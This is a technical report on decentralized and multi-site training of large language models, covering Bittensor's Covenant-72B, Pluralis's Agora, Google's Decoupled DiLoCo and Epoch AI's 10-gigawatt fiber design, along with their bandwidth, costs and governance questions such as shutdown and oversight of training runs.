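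The validator decided whose work counted. Bittensor allows several validators, who must deposit their own tokens and can lose them for cheating. But in the 2025 version of Gauntlet, only the validator with the largest deposit supplied the list of contributors and the saved copies of the model. Lidin and colleagues say they did this for simplicity and that later versions could share these tasks among validators.

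Every update also passed through Cloudflare. If the company had closed the accounts, training would have stopped, at least until participants moved to another provider. The storage follows a common standard, so the move might not have taken long.

Bittensor was also a weak point. Covenant AI left the network on April 9, 2026, a month after announcing the model. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the network alone. Dare said that Steeves had suspended token payments to Covenant AI's projects and sold tokens to pressure the company. Steeves responded publicly but did not address the accusations. They come from one side of a dispute, but by Bittensor's own account, only three people managed upgrades to the network.

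The price of TAO fell by 15 percent within two hours of the announcement. A fall like that reduces the dollar value of what participants earn in tokens, while those who rent chips still pay for them in dollars. No contract keeps them from leaving an open run.

Dare said that Covenant AI would continue its work elsewhere. In July 2026, its researchers published a revised SparseLoCo paper that still described the 72-billion-parameter run as the largest of its kind. The part of Bittensor that had hosted the run continued as Teutonic and planned to train a trillion-parameter model, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). At 16 bytes per parameter, a full replica of that model would need about 16,000 gigabytes, so each participant would need at least 12 servers with eight B200s each, unless several participants could share one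 copy.

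## Protocol Models and Agora: dividing one model among many participants

In INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, every participant held a full copy of the model, which ruled out small machines. Alexander Long of the startup Pluralis Research told Fortune (2025) that he wanted to train only a portion of the model on each computer. His company does this with pipeline parallelism.

### What the machines send each other

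Suppose four machines each hold a quarter of a model's layers. The first turns each token of text into a list of numbers, runs the list through its layers and sends the results, called activations, to the second. The list for each token has the same length whenever it passes between machines. This length is called the model's width and written d. The last machine predicts the next tokens and measures the error.

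In the backward pass, the last machine calculates how a small change to each number it received would change the error, and sends those values back to the third machine. The third uses them to calculate the gradient for its own parameters and the corresponding values to send to the second. So d numbers per token cross each boundary in each direction, while the parameters and their gradients stay on the machine that holds them.

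A pipeline stops working if one machine goes missing. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by having several machines hold the same group of layers, called a stage. Each small batch takes its own route through the stages, and faster machines receive more of the work. If a machine disappears, its batches go to another in the same stage. Machines also move from underused stages to overloaded ones.

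### The square-cube law

It might seem hopeless to send activations over the internet for every batch, but the problem shrinks as models grow. One layer of a typical language model has about 12d² parameters. The forward pass takes two operations per parameter, so for each token

computation ≈ 24d² FLOP

communication = d numbers

and each number sent pays for 24d operations. Doubling the width quadruples the computation but only doubles the communication. Ryabinin and colleagues call this the square-cube law because they counted a whole batch of n tokens passing through n × n matrices, which takes about n³ operations and sends n² numbers.

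Take a chip that really achieves 50 trillion operations per second, holds one layer, and sends its activations at 16 bits per number:

| Width | Parameters in the layer | Computing time per token | Data sent per token | Bandwidth to keep up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 201 million | 8 microseconds | 66 kilobits | 8.1 Gbps |
| 8,192 | 805 million | 32 microseconds | 131 kilobits | 4.1 Gbps |

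Putting four layers on the machine would cut the bandwidth it needs to a quarter, since only the last layer's output leaves it. But wider layers and extra layers both take more memory, which limits how far small machines can use either.

Ryabinin and colleagues tested the effect on older V100 chips connected at 500 Mbps. The chips were busy 32 percent of the time at a width of 4,096 and 82 percent at 12,288, the width of GPT-3. A round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds, typical between continents, lowered these figures to 15 and 60 percent.

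They then trained a language model for about four weeks on 400 cheap cloud chips that the provider could reclaim at any time. It learned about as well per step as a model trained conventionally on 128 better chips. However, it had only a billion parameters, because each group of 16 layers shared one set. It used as much computation as a 13-billion-parameter model but had far fewer parameters to store and synchronize.

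### Protocol Models: a hundredfold compression

Household connections are far slower than this, and activations are harder to compress than gradients. When replicas average compressed gradients, many of the errors cancel out, but in a pipeline every later layer works from distorted activations and adds its own distortions. In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) tried three standard ways of compressing activations and could not train a model with any of them at close to hundredfold compression.

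Their own method, which Pluralis also calls Protocol Models, changes the model so that there is less to send. A point in a room takes three coordinates to describe, but two are enough if everybody knows it lies on a particular sheet of paper. Similarly, Ramasinghe and colleagues force the layers to keep all their results in a subspace with k dimensions out of d.

This works because each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total. What crosses a boundary is

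X = E + S

where E contains the tokens' starting values and S is the sum of what the layers have added. Every machine can look up E for itself. S always lies in the subspace, whose directions are the columns of a matrix U that every machine also has. The sender transmits S × U, which has k numbers per token, and the receiver recovers the full activations:

X = E + (S × U) × Uᵀ

With d = 4,096 and k = 40, this reduces the data sent by a factor of 102. The same compression works for gradients in the backward pass, because the earlier layers can only change their output within the subspace and so don't need the parts of the gradient outside it.

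Pluralis calls the compression lossless, which is true only for a model built to satisfy the restriction. Ramasinghe and colleagues justify the restriction by showing that the matrices it applies to drift toward a few dominant directions in ordinary training anyway. They also let the subspace shift slightly every 500 steps. A 640-million-parameter model trained this way on 12 billion tokens did marginally better than an unrestricted one, with a perplexity of 12.53 against 12.61. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) criticizes the method as intrusive because it restricts the parameters and needs a modified optimizer. The paper proposes learning the compression during training instead.

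In the largest test in *Subspace Networks*, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 64 modest L4 chips in North America, Europe and Asia. They split the model into 32 stages of one layer each and never put two consecutive stages in the same region. Over connections of 60 to 350 Mbps, the model trained as fast as it did on chips in one region with connections of at least 16 Gbps. Without compression, training was 13 times slower. However, one team rented and controlled all the chips, so the test gives little evidence of how well the method would work among unreliable strangers.

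Pluralis tried that next, in a public run called Node0 in September 2025. Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, counts 303 active participants and more than 1,700 consumer-grade chips over the three weeks. Many participants had connections slower than 100 Mbps. The 7.5-billion-parameter model processed 36 billion tokens, and its loss stayed close to a conventional run's, finishing at 2.75. But the run used only about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a thirty-seventh of INTELLECT-1's compute, and processed only about five tokens per parameter. Machines in the same stage also had trouble staying in sync, and some averaged with only a tenth of their peers.

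### Agora

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues described the next system, Agora, in *Agora* (July 2026). They used it to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens over 40 days in May and June. They put the computation at 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, about half of INTELLECT-1's and a sixteenth of Covenant-72B's.

The model had seven stages. A middle stage held about 0.9 billion parameters and took up 14.5 gigabytes at 16 bytes per parameter, compared with 138 gigabytes for the whole model. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes was therefore enough, though participants also needed 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory, a 200 Mbps download speed and a delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. This is consumer hardware, but it exceeds what the average household has. The median contributor had 703 Mbps.

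330 contributor machines took part, with about 60 connected at any time. They joined 669 times and left 607 times. When many left at once around step 40,000, the loss got worse for a while and then recovered without intervention. The network processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Per unit of rated chip speed, that was 63 percent of what a cluster of H100s achieves on a similar model. Bandwidth above the 200 Mbps minimum made no difference. Machines with longer delays did up to 40 percent less work, partly because they also tended to have weaker chips.

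Machines in the same stage hold copies of the same layers, so these copies can drift apart as they do in DiLoCo, though on a smaller scale. Agora's copies each take their own training steps, and every 20 steps they average 5 percent of their parameters in the background, so each parameter is averaged once every 400 steps. The last stage slowed the whole pipeline, but Pluralis limited it to 16 machines because additional copies might have diverged. A larger network would probably need more stages rather than more machines per stage, which would mean a bigger model and a longer route for every batch.

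Avraham and colleagues judged Pluralis-8B by its training loss, which ended at 2.41. A reference run in one cluster did slightly better, though it lasted only 27,000 steps to Pluralis-8B's 60,000 and the comparison covers only those steps. The reference used the same compression and sparse averaging, so the comparison shows that unreliable machines did little harm, but not how much the compression hurt performance. Without the subspace restriction, the model would have had about 12 billion parameters. Pluralis also stopped training well before the end of the planned schedule, with the learning rate still above 60 percent of its peak, so the method can probably reach a lower loss.

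### The Authorizer

Anyone could ask to join Pluralis-8B, but a central service called the Authorizer controlled admission. It checked that a machine had an approved type of chip, enough memory and a good enough connection, and was running an unmodified copy of the software. It then assigned the machine to whichever stage was short of computing power. It admitted 208 of the 612 clients that tried to join and rejected the rest, mostly because the run was full.

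Each admitted machine received a signed credential that expired after a short time. Other machines could check the signature themselves, so the Authorizer was not involved in the training traffic. Once its credential expired, a machine could no longer connect to the others. The run was permissionless in the sense that nobody had to know Pluralis or ask a person for approval, but Pluralis could still expel participants by declining to renew their credential.

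### Who can copy the model, and who can stop it

Pluralis could have assembled the complete model at any time, because it ran every machine in the first and last stages, kept four machines in each middle stage, and saved copies of every stage as training went on. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights, but that was true only of the contributors, who could join only the five middle stages.

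Without such an operator, a participant could collect the stages one at a time by joining the network repeatedly. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes to prevent this by changing the stages periodically so that old and new ones don't fit together. As a simple illustration, one stage could double all the numbers it sends while the next halves the numbers it receives. The model behaves as before, but a first stage copied before the change no longer works with a second stage copied after it. Changing the stages every 30 seconds made a finished model 3 percent slower to respond, and the method added 1.6 percent to training time. It doesn't protect against participants who together hold all the stages and copy them at the same moment.

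Pluralis, or a government with authority over it, could also have stopped Pluralis-8B at any time by switching off the first stage, the last stage or the Authorizer. The contributors could not have stopped it even if all 60 had left, because Pluralis's own machines would still have covered every stage, as they did for the first 5,000 steps. The first and last stages alone made up 30 percent of the pooled computing power.

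The software is public, so contributors could in principle have set up their own Authorizer and carried on. But the first and last stages existed only on Pluralis's machines and in its saved copies, so contributors would have needed to replace them.

### The developers' case and the objections

Pluralis wants to remove these dependencies eventually. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) sets out the goal of an "uncensored", publicly owned competitor to the few companies that now provide the leading models, with access guaranteed to all. Keeping the model in pieces is meant to fund this. If anyone could download the finished model, few people would pay the network to run it, and the contributors would earn little. But keeping it in pieces also limits the promised openness, since users could query the model but not download and study it. Access would also last only as long as somebody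 kept every stage running.

In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), Long acknowledges the main danger of collective training, which is that nobody could halt the model on their own. He argues that decentralized training still lowers the overall risk, because it happens in the open and spreads decisions among many people. Pluralis-8B supports the claim about openness. A public dashboard showed the model's loss, its test scores and where the machines were, which is more than most companies reveal during training. The claim about spreading decisions remains untested, because Pluralis chose the model and the data and set the rules for joining.

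Kryś and colleagues consider the lack of an off-switch one of the main governance problems of decentralized training, along with the spread of dangerous capabilities. Some of what worries critics is a design goal for the developers. Pluralis Research's *Overview* of Agora states that if a jurisdiction revoked contracts for cloud chips at short notice, training should slow but not stop. A network that could do this would also survive an order to stop a dangerous run, even if people could watch the run on a dashboard. There might also be no obvious party for the law to hold responsible.

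Sabotage is a more immediate problem. In a pipeline, one participant's false numbers pass straight into everyone else's calculations. *SENTINEL* (2026) is an attempt to verify each stage's work, but Pluralis lists defenses against hostile participants as future work. For now, it relies mainly on the Authorizer to check participants' software and exclude people, so removing the Authorizer would make the network more vulnerable to sabotage, even though it would also make it harder to shut down.

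In the most recent run, in September 2026, Pluralis tested a new version of Agora by training a 13-billion-parameter model on 62 billion tokens. Machines now pass activations directly to each other instead of through a separate program, which makes the run less dependent on the company. But participants now rely on the company to find each other, through a central service on its own servers, according to Pluralis Research's *Training Architecture*. They previously used a directory spread across their own machines, but its lookups became about ten times slower in the spring run once outsiders joined.

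## Decoupled DiLoCo: one company's runs across distant regions

Pluralis designed Agora for strangers whose computers join and leave during a run. A company that trains on its own hardware has a similar problem once it uses enough chips, because some are always breaking. In April 2026 Google published Decoupled DiLoCo, a version of DiLoCo in which no replica has to wait for another. It is mainly meant to keep a very large run going when hardware fails, but it also lets a company spread the replicas across distant data centers.

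In ordinary data parallelism, all the chips take each step together, so one failed chip stops the rest. Newer "elastic" systems drop the affected group of chips and continue with a smaller batch, but the whole cluster still pauses while it reorganizes. Streaming DiLoCo, which merges the model piece by piece, has the same weakness because its replicas move in lockstep. Douillard and colleagues compare the problem to the CAP theorem, the database design principle that when a network breaks, a system can keep all its copies identical or keep working, but not both. Ordinary training keeps the copies identical, but Decoupled DiLoCo lets them differ for a while so that training can continue.

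### How the replicas and the synchronizer work together

Each replica trains on its own share of the data at its own speed. A central program, the synchronizer, holds the shared model and the outer momentum. It needs little computing power, so it runs on ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips.

In its experiments, Google split the model into 24 fragments of roughly equal size. The synchronizer merged one fragment per step, so each fragment was merged once every 24 steps, about four times as often as in INTELLECT-1. The chips kept training during each exchange, which could take up to two steps.

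After every step, a replica reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment. When a fragment is due, the synchronizer waits only until a minimum number of replicas have reported. Google usually set this minimum at one. The synchronizer then collects the fragment from those replicas and gives each version a weight:

weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

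Suppose one replica has processed 24 million tokens in 24 steps. Its weight, counting in millions, is 24 × 1 = 24. A slower replica that has taken 12 steps of the same size gets 12 × 1 = 12. A third has lost half its chips and processed 12 million tokens in 24 smaller steps, so it gets 12 × 0.5 = 6. The second and third replicas have processed the same number of tokens, but the third used smaller batches, which give noisier gradients, so the formula gives it half the weight.

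With a minimum of one, the synchronizer could end up merging a single replica at a time. To avoid this it uses up some of the spare time in each exchange:

spare time = 2 × step time − (time to reach the minimum + time to merge)

Suppose a step takes 10 seconds, the first report arrives after 3 seconds, and merging takes 7 seconds. There are then 10 seconds to spare. The synchronizer waits for part of that time and includes any replica that reports during the wait in the merge. The chips lose no time because they are still working on their next steps.

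Decoupled DiLoCo also merges updates differently from DiLoCo. Google found that the pseudo-gradients of different replicas were almost at right angles, so averaging them cancels most of their length. The average of M pseudo-gradients is 1/√M as long as each one, or 35 percent for 8 replicas and 25 percent for 16. This fits the earlier evidence that much of what separate replicas do is noise and that the outer step has to grow to compensate. Google therefore averages the lengths and directions separately and then multiplies them, which keeps the merged step as long as a typical replica's. This made little difference to text scores with 8 replicas, but with 16 it raised a 2-billion-parameter model's average score from 52.7 to 54.5.

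The synchronizer sends the merged fragment to every replica, and each replica overwrites its own version with it. After a brief absence, a replica continues from its old parameters and picks up new fragments as they arrive. After a longer absence, it copies the model and the optimizer state from a healthy replica while the others keep training. INTELLECT-1's training run, by contrast, had to pause whenever a node joined.

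Which replicas take part in a merge depends on chance differences in timing, so two runs with the same settings would produce different models. The system therefore logs every merge, failure and return, which lets engineers repeat a run and get exactly the same numbers. They can also invent a log full of failures and train a real model that follows it. Google used this approach to test the method at sizes far beyond its actual experiments.

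### A million simulated chips

The tests assume that each chip fails once a year on average, a rate that Douillard and colleagues call aggressive. With 1.2 million chips, one would then fail about every 26 seconds. The table gives the simulated share of the cluster's time that goes into useful training:

| Method | 150,000 chips | 300,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
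| Ordinary data parallelism | 72% | 57% | 27% | 18% |
| Elastic data parallelism | 88% | 80% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 replicas | 98% | 96% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 replicas | 99% | 98% | 93% | 86% |

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the method, compares the method's 88 percent with 27 percent for ordinary data parallelism. The fairer comparison is with the 58 percent for elastic data parallelism, since Google already has elastic systems. A run on one of those would still take about one and a half times as long as a run with Decoupled DiLoCo.

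The simulated cluster sizes are plausible. Epoch AI's sketch of a future 10-gigawatt run has 3.7 million chips, or about 370,000 per gigawatt, and companies have begun to build gigawatt-scale clusters. Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Prometheus*, credit Meta's with making its Muse models possible. In simulation, eight replicas raise the useful share from 80 to 96 percent at 300,000 chips, which is close to that scale. The gain would be smaller if each chip failed less than once a year.

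This gain does not depend on distance. Eight replicas with a total of 1.2 million chips do as well as one elastic cluster of 150,000, because a failure holds up only the replica in which it happens. All eight replicas could be in one building. A company may therefore adopt the method to cope with failures on a single campus, and it would then already have most of the software it needs to train across several.

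The saving in bandwidth matters only when the replicas are apart. Google simulated a model of 5 billion parameters at eight data centers whose chips stay busy 95 percent of the time:

| Method | Gbps needed, 1-second steps | Gbps needed, 5-second steps |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 198 | 40 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 bits per number | 3.3 | 0.68 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits per number | 0.84 | 0.17 |

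The announcement uses the figures 198 and 0.84. Shortening the numbers from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of four in the difference, and it raised the loss by only 0.09 percent in a real training test. Shortening them further ruined the model, raising the loss by 32 percent at 2 bits and 83 percent at 1 bit. Covenant AI managed with 2 bits using SparseLoCo, which stores its rounding errors and sends them later.

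These requirements are for a small model. If steps still took 5 seconds, a model of 500 billion parameters would need a hundred times the bandwidth, or about 17 Gbps at 4 bits per number. Few households have a connection that fast, but 17 Gbps is less than a twentieth of the 400 Gbps link each chip had in the clusters that trained Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

### Four regions and two generations of chips

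Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across the United States, with one replica in the Midwest, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and three in the West. According to Douillard, the connections between the four regions carried 2 to 5 Gbps. At 16 bits per parameter, sending the whole model at those speeds takes 38 to 96 seconds, but sending an average fragment takes 1.6 to 4 seconds. The exchanges fit within a single training step, and the run went about as fast as one with all eight replicas in the same data center.

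Douillard reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same connections. In the research paper, Douillard and colleagues call the comparison somewhat contrived, because nobody had reserved extra bandwidth between the sites, as a company planning a large conventional run would. Separating the replicas added almost no time, which is the more useful result.

Douillard adds that data centers can get 2 to 5 Gbps from existing internet connections. This weakens one argument that a split frontier run would be hard to hide. The Transformer article pointed to both the size of the sites and the construction of fiber between them. If the method works for much larger models, a company might not have to build new fiber, though its data centers would be as conspicuous as before.

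Because no replica has to wait for the others, they do not need the same hardware. Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model on a mixture of two generations of its own TPU chips, with four replicas on each. The slowest replica was 18 percent behind the fastest, and the researchers added another 10 percent of random variation in speed. They then compared three rules for when to merge:

| Rule | Useful training time | Text score | Vision score |
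|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all 8 replicas | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Merge as soon as one reports | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Merge after one reports and a short wait | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Merging whatever arrives first keeps every chip busy but damages the model, because most merges then contain a single replica. Waiting briefly for more replicas fixes this without slowing training. This helps any company that buys chips in several batches, because new generations don't reach all its data centers at once and older chips would otherwise drop out of its largest runs.

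The same flexibility lets a run pick up spare chips. In one test, Google started with four replicas and added others from time to time, imitating data centers that have unused capacity at night. The total computation stayed the same, so the run finished sooner with extra replicas. Doubling the replicas for half of the computation cut training time by 25 percent. Elastic data parallelism got no faster with the same extra chips, because reorganizing and sending data to distant sites took up the time they saved. Text scores were about the same either way.

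A run like this has no fixed size or list of sites. An inspector who visited a data center at noon might find no evidence of a run that uses it every night. But the company's scheduling records would show which sites the run had used, and the synchronizer has to keep a current list of the replicas taking part. Google directed the whole experiment within one country and could have stopped it by turning off the synchronizer.

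### Why equal scores do not settle the frontier case

Google compared Decoupled DiLoCo with data parallelism on versions of its Gemma 4 models. These are average test scores for real training runs with eight replicas and no simulated failures:

| Model | Training tokens | Text, data parallelism | Text, Decoupled DiLoCo | Vision, data parallelism | Vision, Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
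| 2 billion parameters | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion parameters | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion parameters | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| 5 billion parameters | 1 trillion | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Mixture-of-experts, 2.8 billion active | 170 billion | 68.4 | 67.9 | 54.9 | 55.1 |

The failures did little harm to the model's performance. Under the failure conditions of a 1.2-million-chip cluster, the 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens scored 69.8 on text benchmarks with Decoupled DiLoCo and 69.7 with elastic data parallelism.

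Douillard and colleagues conclude that the two methods perform equally well. That is nearly right at these sizes, but the tests are not very sensitive. In another Google experiment, the team trained 2-billion-parameter models for a fixed number of steps and gave them varying amounts of extra computation through temporary replicas. One run used about a third more computation than another, yet their text scores were 61.1 and 61.0. The scaling results for the original DiLoCo suggested that training a model of about this size with eight replicas requires roughly a third more computation. A loss of that size in Google's new runs could therefore go undetected in the text scores.

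The vision tests seem to be more sensitive. In the same experiment, the extra computation raised the vision average from 45.9 to 48.8. Decoupled DiLoCo is behind on vision by 0.6 to 2.1 points in all of the first three rows of the table, where the models trained on about 13 to 16 tokens per parameter. The gap is gone in the run with a trillion tokens. Similarly, a 2-billion-parameter model was slightly behind data parallelism at 26 billion tokens and slightly ahead at 1.3 trillion. Longer training appears to help, which is encouraging because developers now usually train models for much longer than those in the first three rows.

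Further training after pretraining gave noisier results. Google gave three versions of the 5-billion-parameter model the same short period of further training. On a set of school mathematics problems, the data-parallel version scored 23.8, while the Decoupled DiLoCo versions scored 35.4 without simulated failures and 28.7 with them. On a harder test of general knowledge, the data-parallel version did better, scoring 21.4 against 18.6 and 18.3 for the others. Neither result is strong evidence for either method, because two models that differed only in their simulated failures ended up almost seven points apart on the mathematics problems.

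The larger uncertainty is about size. By the formula 6ND, the run with 5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens used

C ≈ 6 × (5 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹²) = 3 × 10²² FLOP

which is about the same as Pluralis-8B and half of INTELLECT-1. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of when it sketched its 10-gigawatt example used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 17,000 times as much. The simulated cluster of 1.2 million chips tells us how such a run might cope with failures, but the model that Google trained to go with it was tiny by comparison, and the real hardware numbered in the thousands of chips.

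There is reason to expect the method to hold up, since the penalty for using several replicas has mostly shrunk as models grew, and a company with a handful of enormous data centers would not need more than about eight. The number of replicas matters more for anyone hoping to use many small sites. With 16 replicas, a 2-billion-parameter model's vision score fell to 33.6, from 37.6 with 8. Douillard and colleagues think larger models and longer training would reduce the decline, but they did not test more than 16 replicas.

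Google has not said that it trains its leading models with this method. Douillard describes tightly synchronized training as highly effective for the current generation of models and Decoupled DiLoCo as preparation for later generations. A company could quite possibly pretrain a frontier model this way across a few regions and lose little, but nobody has published a run that proves it.

### Core Automation: two sites 9,000 miles apart

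Google's four regions were all in one country. In November 2026 Core Automation, which wrote a *Hitchhiker's guide to training on compute islands*, reported a run across two sites about 9,000 miles apart. It trained a mixture-of-experts model with about 32 billion parameters over a 25 Gbps link.

No country's mainland is 9,000 miles across, so the run almost certainly took place under two governments. Light in a fiber needs at least 72 milliseconds to travel that far, which hardly matters when replicas merge only occasionally. Limited bandwidth adds a longer delay. Sending 32 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes about 20 seconds at 25 Gbps. That would be a long wait at every step, but the transfer can easily overlap with a few minutes of training.

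Core Automation combines the replicas with a method it calls butterfly mixing. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues use "mixing" for the partial averaging in gossip methods, and a butterfly is a standard pattern for choosing which replicas average with each other. With eight replicas in a row, each one averages first with its neighbor, then with the replica two places away, and then with the one four places away. After three rounds, every replica has the average of all eight, although it has exchanged data with only three others. Doubling the number of replicas adds one round.

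The pattern suits two distant sites. If the first four replicas are at one site and the last four at the other, the first two rounds stay within each site and only the third crosses the long link. A system could also run the local rounds often and the distant one rarely. With random partners, more than half of the exchanges would cross the link on average, since four of each replica's seven possible partners are at the other site.

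The company reported about 1 percent fewer bits per byte than standard training with the same computation. Bits per byte measures how much information the model still lacks, on average, to predict each byte of a text, so lower is better. Under the scaling law that Charles and colleagues fitted, a standard run would need about 20 percent more computation to match that result.

Core Automation's 1 percent gain may have the same kind of origin as the small gains that DiLoCo's outer step brings even in a single data center, since distance itself is unlikely to have improved the model. The run is still good evidence that two sites on opposite sides of the world can train one model without making it worse. It is much weaker evidence about twenty sites, because the penalty for splitting training has always been smallest with two.

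## Two plans for joining large data centers, in the United States and Europe

The models that Google and Core Automation trained across sites were much smaller than the leading ones, but two studies have worked out what a frontier run over distant sites might involve. In 2025, Epoch AI designed a 10-gigawatt run for the eastern United States, and in July 2026, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele proposed that European countries pool their data centers. Both plans respond to the great difficulty of getting enough electricity in one place.

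### Twenty-three power plants

Ten gigawatts is more than the largest US power plant, the Grand Coulee Dam, can produce. The chief executive of NextEra, the country's largest utility, has said some locations could readily supply 1 gigawatt but supplying 5 would take some work.

Epoch AI therefore looked for existing power plants that stand idle most of the time. Utilities build for peak demand, so they have a lot of equipment they seldom use. The Rock Springs gas plant in Maryland, for example, generates only 2 percent of what it could in a year. Epoch AI took gas plants with a capacity above 300 megawatts, subtracted their average output in 2024, and chose 23 that had between 307 and 779 megawatts to spare. The plants are in nine states, from Wisconsin to New Jersey and down to Georgia, and their spare capacity totals 10,031 megawatts. Two of the Georgia plants are only about 300 meters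 apart, and two in New Jersey are about a kilometer apart, so a company could probably manage with 21 campuses.

The list is a rough guide to where power is available. Epoch AI doubts that these particular plants could supply so much of their capacity to data centers. A plant that runs only at times of peak demand does so because the rest of the grid needs its power, so the data centers would have to slow down during those hours. The slowdown may be small. According to an estimate that Epoch AI cites, the US grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centers if they cut back for the equivalent of 22 hours a year.

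### Six petabits per second

The design uses ordinary data parallelism, so all 23 sites exchange full gradients at every step. This needs far more bandwidth than DiLoCo, but it avoids the risk that infrequent merging would harm a model of this size.

The imaginary model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion process any given token, and it trains on 2,000 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10¹²) × (2 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP

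There may not be enough text for the run, since Thérien and colleagues cited an estimate of 300 trillion available tokens, less than a sixth of what it would need. Epoch AI expects that a company with this much computing power would use much of it for reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data, which are easier to spread across sites. It chose pure pretraining as the hardest case.

The time available for each exchange depends on the batch size. Epoch AI extrapolates from published experiments to a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, about 17 times DeepSeek-V3's. The run would then take 1.8 million steps, so each step could last 4.8 seconds if the run were to finish in 100 days. Epoch AI allows another quarter of a second for the exchange.

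The fiber forms a ring 4,800 kilometers long. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel that far in glass, and the switches at the 23 sites add less than a millisecond. Sending the data takes longer. Because it travels around the ring in both directions at once, each link has to carry roughly one full gradient each way. At 6 petabits (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) per second, this takes

(72 × 10¹² × 16 bits) / (6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second) ≈ 0.19 seconds

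or about 0.22 seconds with the delay. Even if every chip sat idle during every exchange, the run would take less than 5 percent longer, or at most five extra days. In practice the chips could start sending the gradients for the model's last layers while they were still calculating those for the earlier ones, so the loss should be smaller.

Each link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable that carries 200 terabits per second. An ordinary business connection, with a speed of 10 Gbps and a delay of 100 milliseconds, would be far too slow. It could exchange a model's gradient in under a second only if the model had no more than about 560 million parameters.

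The batch size is probably the least certain number in the design, because nobody has trained with batches anywhere near a billion tokens on 2,000 trillion tokens of text. If the best batch size were half as large, training would take twice as many steps, and the exchanges would add about 9 percent to the training time instead of 5. With DeepSeek's batch size, they would add about 80 percent. More fiber or a method that needs less bandwidth, such as Decoupled DiLoCo, would avoid much of this delay.

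### What the fiber would cost

Epoch AI compares the cost of the network with the cost of everything it would connect:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Fiber and its installation, 4,800 km | $290 million |
| Switches for 23 sites | $120 million |
| Data center construction | $90 billion |
| Servers with AI chips | $150 billion |

The network costs $410 million, less than 0.5% of the cost of the buildings and less than 0.2% of the cost of the whole project. Most of that pays for digging. Burying the cable costs about $53,000 per kilometer, compared with about $6,700 for the 120 pairs of fiber inside it. A company unsure about the batch size could double the capacity for roughly another $150 million if it did so before filling in the trench.

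The estimate may be too low. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel of the research company SemiAnalysis as saying that Microsoft alone had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers. Those deals presumably cover much more than one training network. But even $10 billion would be about 4 percent of the $240 billion for buildings and servers, so the cost of fiber is unlikely to stop anyone who can afford the chips.

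### Why companies would still build big sites first

Epoch AI expects companies to split their runs across sites only when they have no better option, even though doing so costs little. It expects them to first get as much power as they can at each site, reaching several gigawatts.

One reason is that every link between sites is another thing that can fail, and saving, scheduling and synchronizing a run become more complicated. A company would also have to follow different permit rules, find skilled builders in many places, and get permission to lay fiber across state lines. It could also commit to the wrong network. Any method that works across distant sites also works on a single campus, but the reverse is not true. If researchers found a better training method that needed constant communication, a company with 23 scattered data centers could not use it for its largest runs. The developer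 Crusoe says its data center in Wyoming, planned for 1.8 gigawatts, could eventually grow to 10 gigawatts.

The arguments for linking several smaller sites mostly concern the electricity grid. A utility that builds new lines for one very large customer could have to pay for them itself if that customer went bankrupt. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts take over 55 months to process. The largest US transmission lines carry only 6 or 7 gigawatts over long distances, so a 10-gigawatt campus would need more than one of them. Epoch AI thinks that above 10 gigawatts these difficulties will outweigh the advantages of a single campus, and that companies will then link sites of between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts each.

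The change seems to be coming earlier than that. In November 2026, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reported that limits on power and cooling were pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centers, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell were developing networks to join them across regions. At the power use per chip in Epoch AI's design, 100,000 chips would need only about 270 megawatts. Epoch AI may well be right that companies prefer large sites, but companies are preparing to link those sites long before any of them reaches 10 gigawatts.

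### What companies have built

NVIDIA has tested exchanges at every step between distant sites. It trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 chips in Chicago, and then on the same number split between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers away. The split run was over 96 percent as fast as the one in Chicago alone. Epoch AI dates the test to May 2025.

The chips in each data center first added up their gradients. The two sites then exchanged only the totals, and each distributed the result to its own chips, so much less data crossed the long link than if every chip had sent its own gradient. The software also cut the data into pieces and sent them while the chips were still computing. Because the replicas averaged gradients at every step, splitting the run should not have affected the model's quality.

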